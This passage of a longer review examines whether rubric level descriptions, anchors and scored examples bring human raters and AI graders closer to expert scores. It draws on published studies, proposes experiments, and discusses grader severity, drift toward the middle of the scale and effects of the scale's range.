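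The adaptive scale is mixed evidence for Smith and Kendall's idea. It still depends on concrete behavior and on scaling each statement in advance, the most laborious part of building a BARS. But it has no printed scale, and raters don't have to match a whole performance to a single point.

### Where anchors helped, and what remains to be tested

How much anchors help seems to depend mostly on what guidance raters would otherwise have. Students with only a single unexplained rating scale agreed more once it had anchors. Navy officers who already had defined criteria gained little, and Burnaska and Hollmann credited their modest gains to the criteria themselves. The best evidence on accuracy comes from Hoffman and colleagues, whose inexperienced raters heard the examples just before watching a short recording. These results are good evidence for explaining each criterion and giving a few examples,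 but much weaker evidence that writing and scaling an anchor for every level is worth the extra work.

These studies do not rule out a benefit from anchoring every level either. Most of the early comparisons lacked correct scores, while Byerly's had them but used few raters and had no group without anchors. A better experiment would give every group the same criteria and definitions and vary only the help with the levels. One group would get bare numbers, another would get examples labeled "effective" and "ineffective", and two more would get anchors, one at three of the five points and the other at all five. If the groups with anchors did no better than the one with labeled examples, developers could skip attaching examples to scores.

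The performances would need to come from several jobs, because Borman's results varied by job. They should include plenty of middling and uneven work, where raters most need help. The experts should set the correct scores without using any of the competing forms, because Byerly's design gave an advantage to the form with five anchors. Half the raters could score the work immediately and the rest a month later, which would show whether anchors help people judge what they see or mainly help them reconstruct what they have forgotten.

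The experiment would need roughly 400 raters per form, or 1,600 for all four, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two forms. Testing the effect of the delay separately for each form would take more raters. Only 77 of the roughly 204 people who started Byerly's study passed the attention checks. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit more than 4,000 people to end up with 1,600.

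## Whether level descriptions bring AI graders closer to human scores

A rubric is easier to test on an AI grader than on people, who can't forget a description once they have read it. A researcher can delete a line from the prompt, run the grader again on the same replies and compare both sets of scores with human ones. Several teams have run experiments like this since 2024, but few changed only the level descriptions, so a rise or fall in agreement often has more than one possible cause.

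### Removing the whole rubric and removing its middle

An early experiment, *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024), compared three prompts with increasing guidance. The first asked models for a general judgment of a text's quality, the second named the criterion, and the third supplied the full guidelines that the human annotators had used. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the human scores was 0.414 with the general prompt, 0.468 with the criterion's name and 0.469 with the full guidelines, so nearly all of the gain came from naming the criterion. The full guidelines helped smaller models more, and they also helped more with scoring how engaging a text was, possibly because people mean different things by "engaging" and the word alone is less informative.

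Yamauchi and colleagues instead took parts out of the BiGGen-Bench template. In their main test, they removed what they call the evaluation criteria, which include both the general criterion and the descriptions of all five levels. The table gives the correlation with human scores, using the average of five scores for each reply.

| Guidance left in the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
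| Criterion, level descriptions and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criterion and level descriptions | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| None of these | 0.487 | 0.346 |

The fall from 0.666 to 0.591 came from removing both the level descriptions and the criterion, so it doesn't show how much the level descriptions alone contribute. Each item in BiGGen-Bench has its own criterion. A grader that isn't told to check whether a reply about dress shoes explains differences between brands may reward good general advice about shoes instead.

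The rubric also mattered more when there was no reference answer. Removing the criterion and descriptions lowered GPT-4o's correlation with human scores by 0.075 when it had a reference answer and by 0.151 when it didn't. For Llama, the drops were 0.086 and 0.235. The rubric and reference answer seem to provide overlapping guidance, since a grader can often infer the criterion from a top-scoring answer. Writing feedback before the score also helped more when the grader had less guidance. It made almost no difference to GPT-4o with the full template, but raised its correlation from 0.422 to 0.487 when it had neither rubric nor reference answer.

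Yamauchi and colleagues tested the effect of level descriptions more directly by keeping the general criterion and removing only some of the descriptions. The correlation with human scores was slightly higher when they described only scores 1 and 5 than in any other version, including the one that described all five. The grader also stayed highly consistent with itself in every version. The researchers concluded that developers should reconsider whether they need descriptions for 2, 3 and 4.

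The paper concludes more broadly that score descriptions are essential for agreement with people, but these results don't fully support that. Agreement fell sharply only when the criterion was removed along with the descriptions.

This evidence alone doesn't justify discarding middle descriptions. BiGGen-Bench criteria are narrow, and a grader given the best and worst answers to a narrow question can probably infer what lies between. The middle levels of empathy may be harder to infer. Correlation across all the replies also depends heavily on telling very good ones from very bad ones, so it would barely rise if a grader got better at separating 3s from 4s. It also doesn't change when a grader scores every reply too high or too low by the same amount, which can be a real problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), for example, graders gave learners' essays the top two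 levels far less often than human raters did.

The models are also old, with the GPT-4o version dating from August 2024 and Llama 3.1 from about the same time. Newer models might need the descriptions even less, or they might follow fine distinctions that these two missed.

### Full descriptions on newer models

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Ten people had rated each sentiment sentence, and fifteen had rated each toxicity sentence, on a scale from 1 to 7.

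The models used three prompts. The shortest contained only the task and the scale, and the second added fuller instructions and three examples. The longest described every point on the scale, but it also added scoring principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples.

The choice of prompt made no practical difference for sentiment. Krippendorff's alpha between the models and the human average was 0.963 or 0.964 with each of the three prompts, which left almost no room for improvement. For toxicity, alpha rose from 0.910 with the shortest prompt to 0.916 with the second and 0.941 with the longest, and the average size of the bias fell from 0.21 to 0.12 points on the seven-point scale. People had agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment, so detail again helped more when the quality being scored was more open to interpretation.

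Most of the gain in alpha came with the prompt that described every level, but any of that prompt's other additions could have produced it. Much of the improvement also came from one unusual scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked for scores in four number ranges and converted them all to the same scale. When the range ran from −3 to 3, the models overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points, probably because a zero looks like "neutral" instead of the middle of a range from harmless to extremely toxic. Longer prompts reduced this error. Describing the middle level is useful when its number is misleading, but an ordinary 1-to-5 scale has less of this problem.

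*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that detailed instructions made a grader's scores much steadier when the researchers reworded the prompt, but only marginally improved how reliably the scores distinguished better work from worse. A developer who sees scores become steadier after adding a rubric could therefore overestimate how much the grader's judgment has improved.

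*Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) provides clearer evidence for detailed rubrics. The paper mainly concerns interviews but includes a side test on school essays. Replacing the essays' own detailed rubric with a generic one lowered Llama 4's weighted kappa with human scores on one set of essays from 0.638 to 0.561. Two human raters agreed with each other at 0.620 on the same set. The generic rubric differed in its criteria as well as its levels, so the test can't show which difference caused the drop. Removing the whole rubric from BiGGen-Bench leaves the same ambiguity.

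### Adding examples, context and separate calls

Huynh and colleagues started with rubrics that human raters had already used and edited them for the grader. The essays came from three writing tasks in a collection of student writing, one argumentative and two based on a source text. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored each essay on four or five criteria, such as organization and word choice.

The first version of the prompt had the model score all the criteria in one call, and the second used a separate call for each criterion. The third kept the separate calls and added three scored essays (one high, one middling and one low) and context about the task. The table shows Kendall's tau between the model's scores and the human scores, averaged across each task's criteria.

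| Task and grader | One call | Separate calls | Separate calls, context and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essay, GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.535 |
| Argumentative essay, Llama | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.520 |
| First source-based essay, GPT-4o | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.675 |
| First source-based essay, Llama | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
| Second source-based essay, GPT-4o | 0.582 | 0.575 | 0.620 |
| Second source-based essay, Llama | 0.573 | 0.613 | 0.625 |

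On the argumentative essays, context and examples made GPT-4o significantly better on all five criteria but made Llama significantly worse on three of them. For word choice, GPT-4o rose from 0.452 to 0.554, while Llama fell from 0.547 to 0.507.

Llama started about where GPT-4o ended up, so the additions may have corrected an error that GPT-4o was making on these essays and Llama was not. If so, whether examples help depends on the grader, and a developer has to test the particular one. For Llama, scoring each criterion in a separate call seems to have mattered more. Huynh and colleagues think that judging every criterion in one conversation lets an early impression influence later scores, much like what psychologists call the halo effect.

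The number of examples also mattered. The original rubrics for scoring whole essays came with 10 to 18 examples, which the researchers cut to three. GPT-4o's tau then fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on the argumentative essays, but rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on the second source-based task, where Llama also improved. The examples for the argumentative essays came with explanations of their scores, while those for the source-based task did not. The explanations may have helped the grader more than the scores themselves, although the two tasks differ in other ways.

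Huynh and colleagues also suggest that complex rubrics reduce agreement. The whole-essay rubric for the argumentative task combines several hard decisions, and GPT-4o agreed with human raters more on most of the separate criteria than on the overall score. But Llama's agreement on the overall score for that task was 0.576, higher than on any single criterion, so complexity alone can't explain both results. The comparison is also rough because the study used different human ratings for the overall score and for the criteria.

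The second set of tests used replies from five models to each of 50 instructions. When the grader gave one overall score from 1 to 5, adding three examples raised tau from 0.536 to 0.585 for GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.578 for Llama, but neither gain was statistically significant. When the grader instead answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each reply, GPT-4o's tau was 0.167 with all the questions in one call and 0.464 with one call per question, because in a single call it tended to answer yes to nearly everything. Adding examples to the separate calls raised GPT-4o's tau only to 0.471 and lowered Llama's from 0.445 to 0.426. These examples came from other instructions with different questions, so they offered little guidance.

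All the essay rubrics kept their level descriptions throughout the study, so it is good evidence about what to add to a scale that already has level descriptions, but not about the effect of the descriptions themselves.

### A scored example in the prompt

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, isolated the effect of a scored example more cleanly. They used RewardBench 2, a benchmark with four replies to each question, one of them correct. The grader scored each reply from 1 to 10 and succeeded only if the correct reply scored higher than the other three, so a tie for the top score counted as a failure.

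For each question, the grader first scored an answer to another question from the same category. That question, answer and score then went into the prompt as a reference. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 71.7% of the time without a reference, 72.4% with a good answer as the reference, and 73.8% with a bad one. Examples from a different category helped as much as those from the same category, so the benefit probably came from seeing how the scale worked rather than from learning about the subject.

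Even this small benefit shrank to 0.2 percentage points when the researchers averaged eight scores for each reply, with accuracy at 81.5% without an example and 81.7% with one. A single sentence stating what to look for added 3.0 percentage points with one score per reply and still added 2.1 with eight.

This seems to be further evidence that the criterion helps more than guidance on the scale, but the task was a weak test of the example's value. The grader had to rank four answers to the same question. If the example lowered all four scores by one point, the ranking would stay the same, even if the scores were now much closer to those of human raters. The example's score also came from the same model, whereas the essay examples had human scores, so the example could show the grader only its own standard.

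The added sentence didn't help every grader either. For mathematics questions, it told the grader to consider whether the reasoning was valid, the steps correct and the final answer accurate. With eight scores per reply, this raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on mathematics from 74.9% to 79.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 75.3%. There were only 183 mathematics questions, but a drop of nearly 14 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The sentence seems harmless, and a developer who tested it only on GPT-5.4 would have had no reason to expect this drop.

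### Graders that agree with each other but not with people

Many developers now use a panel of AI graders from several companies and look at where the graders disagree. An obvious next step is to rewrite the parts of the rubric that cause the most disagreement. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether this brings the graders' scores closer to human scores.

Their panel had five graders: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. One of the Claude models, Opus 5.5, was also the editor. It split each criterion into smaller clauses, and the panel judged a set of practice items on every clause. For each clause, the researchers counted how often pairs of graders reached different verdicts. The editor then rewrote the most disputed clauses, up to half of the clauses in each criterion, with a maximum of five. It had access to the items that had split the panel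 and the graders' reasons, but never to human scores. Where possible, it attached an example that all five graders had passed and one that all five had failed.

Rewriting almost any clause and adding examples might improve a rubric, so Han and Kim created a control version in which the same editor rewrote clauses chosen at random from those it had left alone. Each version had 23 rewritten clauses across the three datasets. If both versions improved agreement equally, searching for disputed clauses would have had no added benefit.

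The measure of agreement with people differed by dataset. For SummEval, which contains news summaries rated by experts from 1 to 5, it was Kendall's tau. For USR, which contains conversations about supplied facts, it was Spearman correlation. For HealthBench, which contains medical conversations, it was a score that gives equal weight to yes and no verdicts.

| Dataset | Change in alpha from the original rubric | Difference in alpha from the random-clause control | Change in agreement with people |
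|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

On SummEval, agreement among the graders (alpha) rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting random clauses produced almost none of this gain, so disagreement was a useful way to find the clauses that graders read differently. Agreement with the experts did not detectably change. The 95% interval for that change, −0.037 to 0.021, allows for a small gain or loss but makes a large gain unlikely.

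On the other two datasets, none of the changes met the standards Han and Kim had set in advance. For HealthBench, the editor changed only 5 of 34 criteria, and these applied to 15% of the test items, so even a large improvement on those items would have been hard to see overall. None of the five had an example the editor could attach. For USR, the graders already agreed well on several qualities, and the dataset was small. These are reasonable explanations, but the experiment can't establish which is right.

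Graders can agree more without becoming more accurate. Suppose the rubric for the grieving mother's chatbot requires the reply to acknowledge her loss, and the graders disagree about whether "I'm sorry for your loss" is enough. The editor adds that a brief condolence counts. All five graders now pass the reply, including two who used to fail it. If the human raters had regarded the phrase as an empty formula, the clearer wording has changed those two graders' correct scores to incorrect ones.

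The editor had no way to know which reading the human raters held. The randomly rewritten version agreed with people slightly better than the targeted one on all three datasets (0.516 versus 0.494 on SummEval). These results give no reason to expect targeted rewriting to help, but they don't prove that it does harm, because the intervals for the differences all included zero.

An editor can fix some errors without human scores. In a preliminary check, one HealthBench criterion required graders to fail any reply that asked the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 read a reply made up entirely of such questions, explained correctly that it should fail, and then marked the criterion as met. The intended meaning was clear and only the link between "fail" and "met" was confusing, so an editor could safely reword that clause. When a clause is open to different interpretations, Han and Kim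 recommend using disagreement to find it, then using a few human scores or the annotators' original instructions to decide what it should mean.

The result comes from one dataset with a positive finding, and the panel included the editor and two other models from the same family. It also concerns clauses within a criterion, not descriptions of what a 2 or a 4 looks like. But the same problem would arise with level descriptions. A language model can easily write a more definite description of a 3, and five graders may follow it faithfully, even if it is no closer to what people meant by a 3. Han and Kim also cite *ResearchRubrics* (2025) for the finding that criteria elaborated by a language model can reduce agreement with people. Their own simpler rewrite, in which the editor could not add new ideas, did not reduce agreement.

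### Human scores made from the same rubric

Human raters usually work from a rubric too. If an AI grader receives the same one, some of its apparent improvement may come from having the raters' instructions rather than from judging the work better.

Suppose human raters score chatbot replies for empathy under a rule that a reply can't get a 5 unless it asks the children's ages. Many warm, useful replies get a 4 as a result. An AI grader without the rule gives some of these replies a 5, so it agrees with the raters less often, even if most people would consider the replies excellent. Adding the rule to the grader's rubric restores the agreement.

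Whether this counts as inflation depends on what the grader is meant to measure. If a school wants a grader to apply its official rubric, giving the grader that rubric produces a real gain in agreement. But if a developer wants to know how much empathy ordinary users would see in the reply, the same gain may overstate the grader's accuracy.

Researchers could separate the two effects by adding a second group of human raters who receive the criterion but no level descriptions. These invented correlations show what the result might look like.

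| Grader's prompt | Humans who used the descriptions | Humans who used only the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion and level descriptions | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Criterion only | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The level descriptions appear to improve the AI grader's correlation with the first group of human raters by 0.08, but with the second group by only 0.01. Most of the benefit would then come from a convention the descriptions share with the first group.

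The existing experiments give only a rough idea of how large this effect is. In the school-essay test, human raters had trained on the detailed rubric, so replacing it with a generic one removed their conventions as well as the detail. Losing those conventions might account for part of Llama 4's 0.077 drop. But sharing a rubric with human raters doesn't guarantee a gain. Murugadoss and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the annotators' own guidelines, and it did no better than with just the criterion's name.

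Huynh and colleagues avoided part of the problem, since the human raters never saw the edited rubrics, and GPT-4o's essay scores still moved closer to theirs. However, the scored essays added to its prompt showed it the human standard, probably better than a description would. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longer prompts also contained sentences with human scores, chosen because people had agreed about them. When Lail and Markham used examples scored by the model, the improvement was small. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but examples plausibly help mainly by showing how people scored.

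### Comparison with human raters

AI graders and human raters seem to benefit from a rubric in similar circumstances. Anchors seemed to help human raters most when the form explained little else, and stating the criterion seems to have helped GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o more than adding detail. Byerly found no significant difference between anchors at five points and anchors at three, and Yamauchi and colleagues similarly found little difference between describing five levels and describing two.

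The reasons may differ, though. GPT-4o's alpha across repeated scores of the same BiGGen-Bench replies was 0.908 with the rubric and 0.909 with only the reference answer. The grader was already almost entirely consistent without the level descriptions, so they could help only by bringing its standard closer to the human raters'.

A panel of different models is more like the group of supervisors Smith and Kendall described, and clearer wording did make the SummEval panel's scores agree more. But psychologists who compared halo and leniency with expert scores had already found that ratings can look better without becoming more accurate. The closest equivalent of frame-of-reference training for an AI grader is a scored example with an explanation from someone whose judgment the developer wants the grader to follow.

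### Isolating the middle levels

None of these studies tests whether describing the middle levels brings current models' scores closer to human ones. An experiment to test this would keep the criterion, replies and output format the same and change only the level descriptions. One version would describe no levels, a second would describe 1 and 5, a third 1, 3 and 5, and a fourth all five.

A fifth version should describe all five levels but swap the descriptions of levels 2 and 4. If a grader gives nearly the same scores after the swap, it is ignoring those descriptions, and rewording the middle levels will not help. If its scores change a lot but the correct descriptions still don't improve agreement with human scores, the grader is following the descriptions, and they are probably at fault.

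All the versions need five levels, because using fewer can raise agreement by itself. In *ResearchRubrics*, graders' agreement with people was about 20 points higher on two-way verdicts than on three-way ones. The prompts should also leave out the reference answer at first, since it can partly replace the rubric. A second round could include it to measure how much the descriptions still add.

The replies should mostly be ones that experts score 2, 3 or 4, because a random sample from a strong chatbot might contain too many 5s to show whether the middle descriptions worked. The main measure should be how often the grader matches the experts' score exactly, with weighted kappa as a second measure. One group of experts should use all five descriptions and another only the criterion, to show how much of any gain comes from sharing a rubric.

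A study with about 625 middling replies would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in exact matches from 50% to 55%, if the descriptions changed a fifth of the scores from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Scoring each reply five times with each combination of five versions and five graders from different companies would take 78,125 calls. Han and Kim made 129,770 calls and paid about $237 for the evaluation. The human scores would cost far more, since three experts in each of the two groups would have to rate all 625 replies, for a total of 3,750 ratings.

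## Whether AI graders use the levels as human raters do

Two careful readers can interpret the same level description differently. Suppose a charity's raters score chatbot replies to grieving people for empathy, and level 4 requires a reply that recognizes the grief and responds suitably. After a few hundred replies, the raters know that most chatbots offer a stock condolence and a list. When a reply to a grieving mother includes one sentence written for her, it stands out, so they give it a 4. An AI grader has the same description but has not seen the other replies. It may compare the reply with what a thoughtful friend would write and give it a 3, without misreading the rubric.

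Human raters learn unwritten standards from the work they have already scored, from colleagues, and from training, including frame-of-reference training, which is designed to teach them. An AI grader has the prompt and whatever standards it learned in training, so a better description of a score of 4 will help only if whoever writes it can put the raters' unwritten standard into words.

### Learner essays scored a level too low

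The clearest case comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, in which Rao and Callison-Burch compared AI graders with people on seven sets of work scored on graded levels. One set has 258 essays from the ELLIPSE collection, written by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Two trained raters scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including grammar and cohesion. Averaging the two raters' scores for each quality gives 1,548 scores.

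The main comparison used five graders. Three were language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The other two were Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, questioned in two formats, Choice and Score. In the human labels, 36.3% of the scores were at levels 4 and 5, but no AI grader put more than 4.2% of its scores there.

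Part of that gap comes from rounding. When one rater gave a 3 and the other a 4, the researchers rounded the average of 3.5 up to 4, and 46.8% of the labels came from such half-way averages. Only 25.4% of the raters' individual scores were 4 or 5. The table shows the effect of the rounding rule and includes Perplexity's Decider, which works like Jev and was added to the study later.

| Grader | Exact matches, halves rounded up | Exact matches, halves rounded down | Average difference from the unrounded human score |
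|---|---|---|---|
| Jev Choice | 13.4% | 29.1% | −1.01 |
| Jev Score | 15.3% | 34.8% | −0.92 |
| Luna | 14.1% | 28.6% | −1.04 |
| DeepSeek | 15.0% | 29.6% | −0.93 |
| Gemini | 29.8% | 57.6% | −0.54 |
| Decider Choice | 47.1% | 62.3% | −0.23 |
| Decider Score | 51.0% | 61.8% | −0.16 |

For comparison, one human rater matched the other exactly 51.4% of the time. Rounding down roughly doubles the exact matches of the first five graders and lifts Gemini above the human figure, so the study's headline accuracies understate how well these graders can do. But four of the five still score about a whole level too low in the last column, which involves no rounding.

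This is severity rather than central tendency, because the graders also overused the bottom of the scale. Only one human label in 1,548 was a 1, while the five graders each gave that score between 30 and 376 times. They were also severe in similar ways. Among four of the graders (Jev Choice and the three language models), weighted kappa averaged 0.38 between pairs, compared with 0.18 between those graders and the human labels.

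The pattern is milder in the other sets of work. On six of the seven, Jev Choice and all three language models gave lower scores on average than people did. This was still true when the researchers asked for more reasoning, used each company's higher-priced model, or had the grader score a whole rubric at once.

### Standards that the rubric leaves out

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters were following conventions the graders weren't given. On the essays, the graders did worst on grammar, matching the label between 0.4% and 19.0% of the time. The grammar levels differ only in quantity, with errors "throughout" at level 1, "many" at level 2, "some" at level 3 and "minimal" at level 4. How many errors count as "some" depends on whose essays the reader has in mind. Raters trained on learners' essays expect many mistakes, but a grader that compares the essay with native writing will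 find the same number too high. Both raters gave one essay a 2 for grammar, while all five graders gave it a 1. Gemini explained that nearly every clause had errors, which is a fair reading of "throughout".

The graders did best on cohesion, with 35.8% to 44.6% exact matches, compared with 45.3% for the human raters. The cohesion levels mention things a reader can find on the page, such as transitional phrases and repetitive linking words. This is only weak support for Smith and Kendall's preference for observable behavior, because the two qualities differ in other ways and the graders still scored cohesion more than half a level too low.

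Absolute wording at the top of a scale causes a different problem. In a set of answers to everyday questions, the top level for factual accuracy requires an answer to be "entirely accurate". People gave that level to 50 of 120 answers, but Jev Choice gave it to 12 of the 118 it scored. One answer wrongly stated that an SD card doesn't require a power supply. Two of the three human raters called it entirely accurate, while all five graders chose "partially accurate", two levels lower. The graders followed the scale's wording more closely than the people did. The raters may have missed the error or taken the top level to mean "good enough to rely on".

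People can also apply the same description differently to different material. Human raters scored how engaging replies were in two sets of chatbot conversations, using identical wording for both. AI graders averaged 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the human labels on the first set, but at most 0.31 below on the second. The human raters gave the top level in 59.4% of ratings on the first set and 34.7% on the second. They may have judged each reply against the others in its set, a comparison that a grader could not infer from a description of a single reply.

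Human scores are sometimes questionable themselves. In HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot replies, the scores for correctness and overall helpfulness correlate at 0.94. This may be a halo effect, in which raters' overall impression of a reply influences their correctness score. If so, an AI grader that checked only the facts would disagree with the human correctness scores because it followed the rubric.

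Random disagreement among the raters can't explain the essay results, because it would produce errors both above and below the label, and 99.5% of Jev Choice's errors were below it. The language models' general instructions, which told them to choose the lower level when a piece of work contradicts itself, can't be the common cause of the low scores either, because Jev never received them and was just as severe.

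A more serious complication is that the raters used each collection's own instructions, while the graders received versions that the researchers had prepared. The researchers turned some questions into statements and paraphrased HelpSteer2's levels. For the essays, they kept the original level descriptions but added a sentence that labels a 5 as "native-like facility", a phrase the original rubric uses only for the top overall score. The researchers suspect that the graders compared the essays with those of native writers, and the added sentence may have encouraged this. They did not check their versions for the other six sets against what the raters had read, so a convention that seems unwritten may have been in the raters' instructions.

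### The grader that came close, and a test

The Decider's results weaken the idea that graders score low simply because the rubric lacks the raters' standards. It received the same rubric as the other graders, also without scored examples, yet in its Score format it matched the essay labels 51.0% of the time, almost as often as the two raters matched each other. The direction of its small error is uncertain because it depends on rounding. In its Choice format, it scores 0.46 levels below the labels when halves round up and 0.004 levels above them when halves round down.

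The Decider's developers built it by further training an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on about 626,000 examples. These included HelpSteer2's human labels, which could explain why it did well on that set. But the essay collection is not among the listed sources, and Rao and Callison-Burch found nothing else in the disclosed data to explain the result on the essays. The Decider may have learned from other scored material how people tend to use a five-point scale. It was not closer to human raters on factual accuracy, though, where it gave the top level to 70 of 117 answers and they gave it to 50 of 120.

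Rao and Callison-Burch propose scoring the essays again with an exemplar for each level and a grammar scale that describes observable features instead of using the "native-like" label. A level might then describe essays in which most verbs agree with their subjects but articles are often missing. It would be best to make these changes one at a time. If removing the label raised the scores by half a level, the researchers' own wording would account for that difference. If only the exemplars helped, examples probably convey the raters' standard better than descriptions do.

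They also suggest giving the graders' text to untrained human readers, which may be the most informative test. If those readers also scored the essays a level too low, that would show that the text alone makes people score as severely. If they scored like the trained raters, the severity would come from the models.

### Clock drawings pulled toward the middle

On another task, AI graders avoided the ends of the scale instead of scoring everything low. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) used a screening test in which older people draw a clock showing ten past eleven. The scale has six levels, each described by a short phrase: not recognizable as a clock (0), severely distorted (1), moderately distorted (2), mildly distorted (3), reasonably accurate (4) and accurate (5). The 597 drawings were spread almost evenly over the levels.

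GPT-5 gave a score of 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that human scorers had rated 0, and a score of 4 to 60 of the 100 they had rated 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same pattern more strongly. Gemini gave a 5 to only three of the 100 drawings that the human scorers had rated 5.

Some movement toward the middle is unavoidable, because any error on a true 0 must be too high and any error on a true 5 must be too low. The researchers therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model they had trained on scored clock drawings. The two models were within one level of the human score about equally often (92% and 91%), but 34.0% of GPT-5's scores erred toward the middle, compared with 25.6% of the trained model's. This difference is real but smaller than GPT-5's errors at the two ends would suggest.

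The researchers then tried two changes to GPT-5's prompt. One added 30 scored drawings, five for each level. The other removed the medical language, in case GPT-5 was avoiding extreme scores because they sounded like a diagnosis.

| Prompt | Correct on true 0s | Correct on true 5s | Average error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level phrases only | 35% | 22% | 0.67 |
| Level phrases and 30 scored drawings | 41% | 52% | 0.56 |
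| Level phrases without medical language | 37% | 5% | 0.82 |

The exemplars helped a lot at the top of the scale but only slightly at the bottom, where GPT-5 still scored about 60% of the worst drawings too high. Removing the medical language made scoring at the top much worse, so caution about diagnosis is probably not the cause. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models have an intrinsic tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. The evidence that the tendency is intrinsic is weak, because they tried only two changes and never wrote fuller level descriptions to clarify words like "mildly" and "moderately", which are as open to interpretation as "some" and "many" in the grammar scale.

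They also point out that GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings whose true score was 4, so it could use the top score. In their view, this shows a scoring habit rather than a failure to see the differences. But GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 22 of the true 5s. A grader that only had a habit of avoiding the top score would give fewer 5s overall but still give more of them to the better drawings. The nearly equal numbers suggest that GPT-5 was not separating 4s from 5s as the human scorers did. It did separate the levels at the bottom, giving a 0 to about a third of the true 0s and to only two of the true 1s, though its boundary there seems to be in the wrong place.

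How much these errors matter depends on the use of the scores. The study's screening rule counts a score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment, so scoring a 0 as a 1 or a 5 as a 4 doesn't change the screening result. Such errors would matter more to a doctor tracking one patient's decline over several years.

### Changing the numbers

The range of a scale can also change a grader's scores, even when the work and the criterion stay the same. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six language models scored 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on every scale. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. Unlike ordinary correlation, this measure of agreement falls when one set of scores is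 uniformly higher than the other.

This is modest support for the shortest scale. The average gap between people and models was 11% to 12% of the range on all three scales. The best scale varied with the task: 0 to 10 for open-ended chatbot answers, and 0 to 100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same, although each task had only 25 items. The six male students changed scales along with the models, and their agreement with each other fell from 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.836 on 0 to 10, so they may account for part of the dip on that scale. Several of the models, including GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, are well behind current ones.

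Unusual ranges have much larger effects. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on thirteen ranges and converted every score to a 0-to-100 scale. On a range from 0.74 to 1.48, 24.0% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those the same grader gave on a 0-to-5 scale. On the narrow range from 0.3 to 0.7, average scores for a set of hard chatbot prompts fell by 9.1 points.

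The worst case was a range from 6.2 to 7.2, where 81.5% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those on a 0-to-100 scale. The grader gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, apparently because it was the round number near the top. But 7.0 is only four fifths of the way from 6.2 to 7.2, so excellent answers came out as 80 instead of 100 after conversion.

Listing every permitted score helped somewhat, but telling the grader to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent response usually helped more. On one set of mathematics problems, this instruction cut the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2%. On the hard chatbot prompts, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because an excellent response is harder to recognize than a correct one. The instruction in effect describes the top level, and its success fits Yamauchi and colleagues' finding that describing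 only the two ends of the scale worked as well as describing every level.

Few developers would choose a range from 6.2 to 7.2, and stronger graders' scores mostly changed less when the range changed. When the range switched between 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Kim and colleagues also tested how well graders separate correct answers from incorrect ones, but they had no human scores, so the study can't show which range brings a grader's scores closest to people's. They did not test graders with a full rubric. Descriptions of the levels might make the numbers matter less, as longer prompts did in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity ratings.

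### Agreement differs by quality

An AI grader may match human raters on one criterion but not on another. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) mainly tested whether language models describe their own behavior accurately. For that test, 151 people and three AI graders rated 25 models' replies on five traits. The table's first column shows how closely the average human and AI ratings of the models correlated.

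| Trait | Correlation between human and AI ratings | Reliability of the human ratings | Correlation adjusted for that reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Responsiveness | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Boldness | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Deference | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

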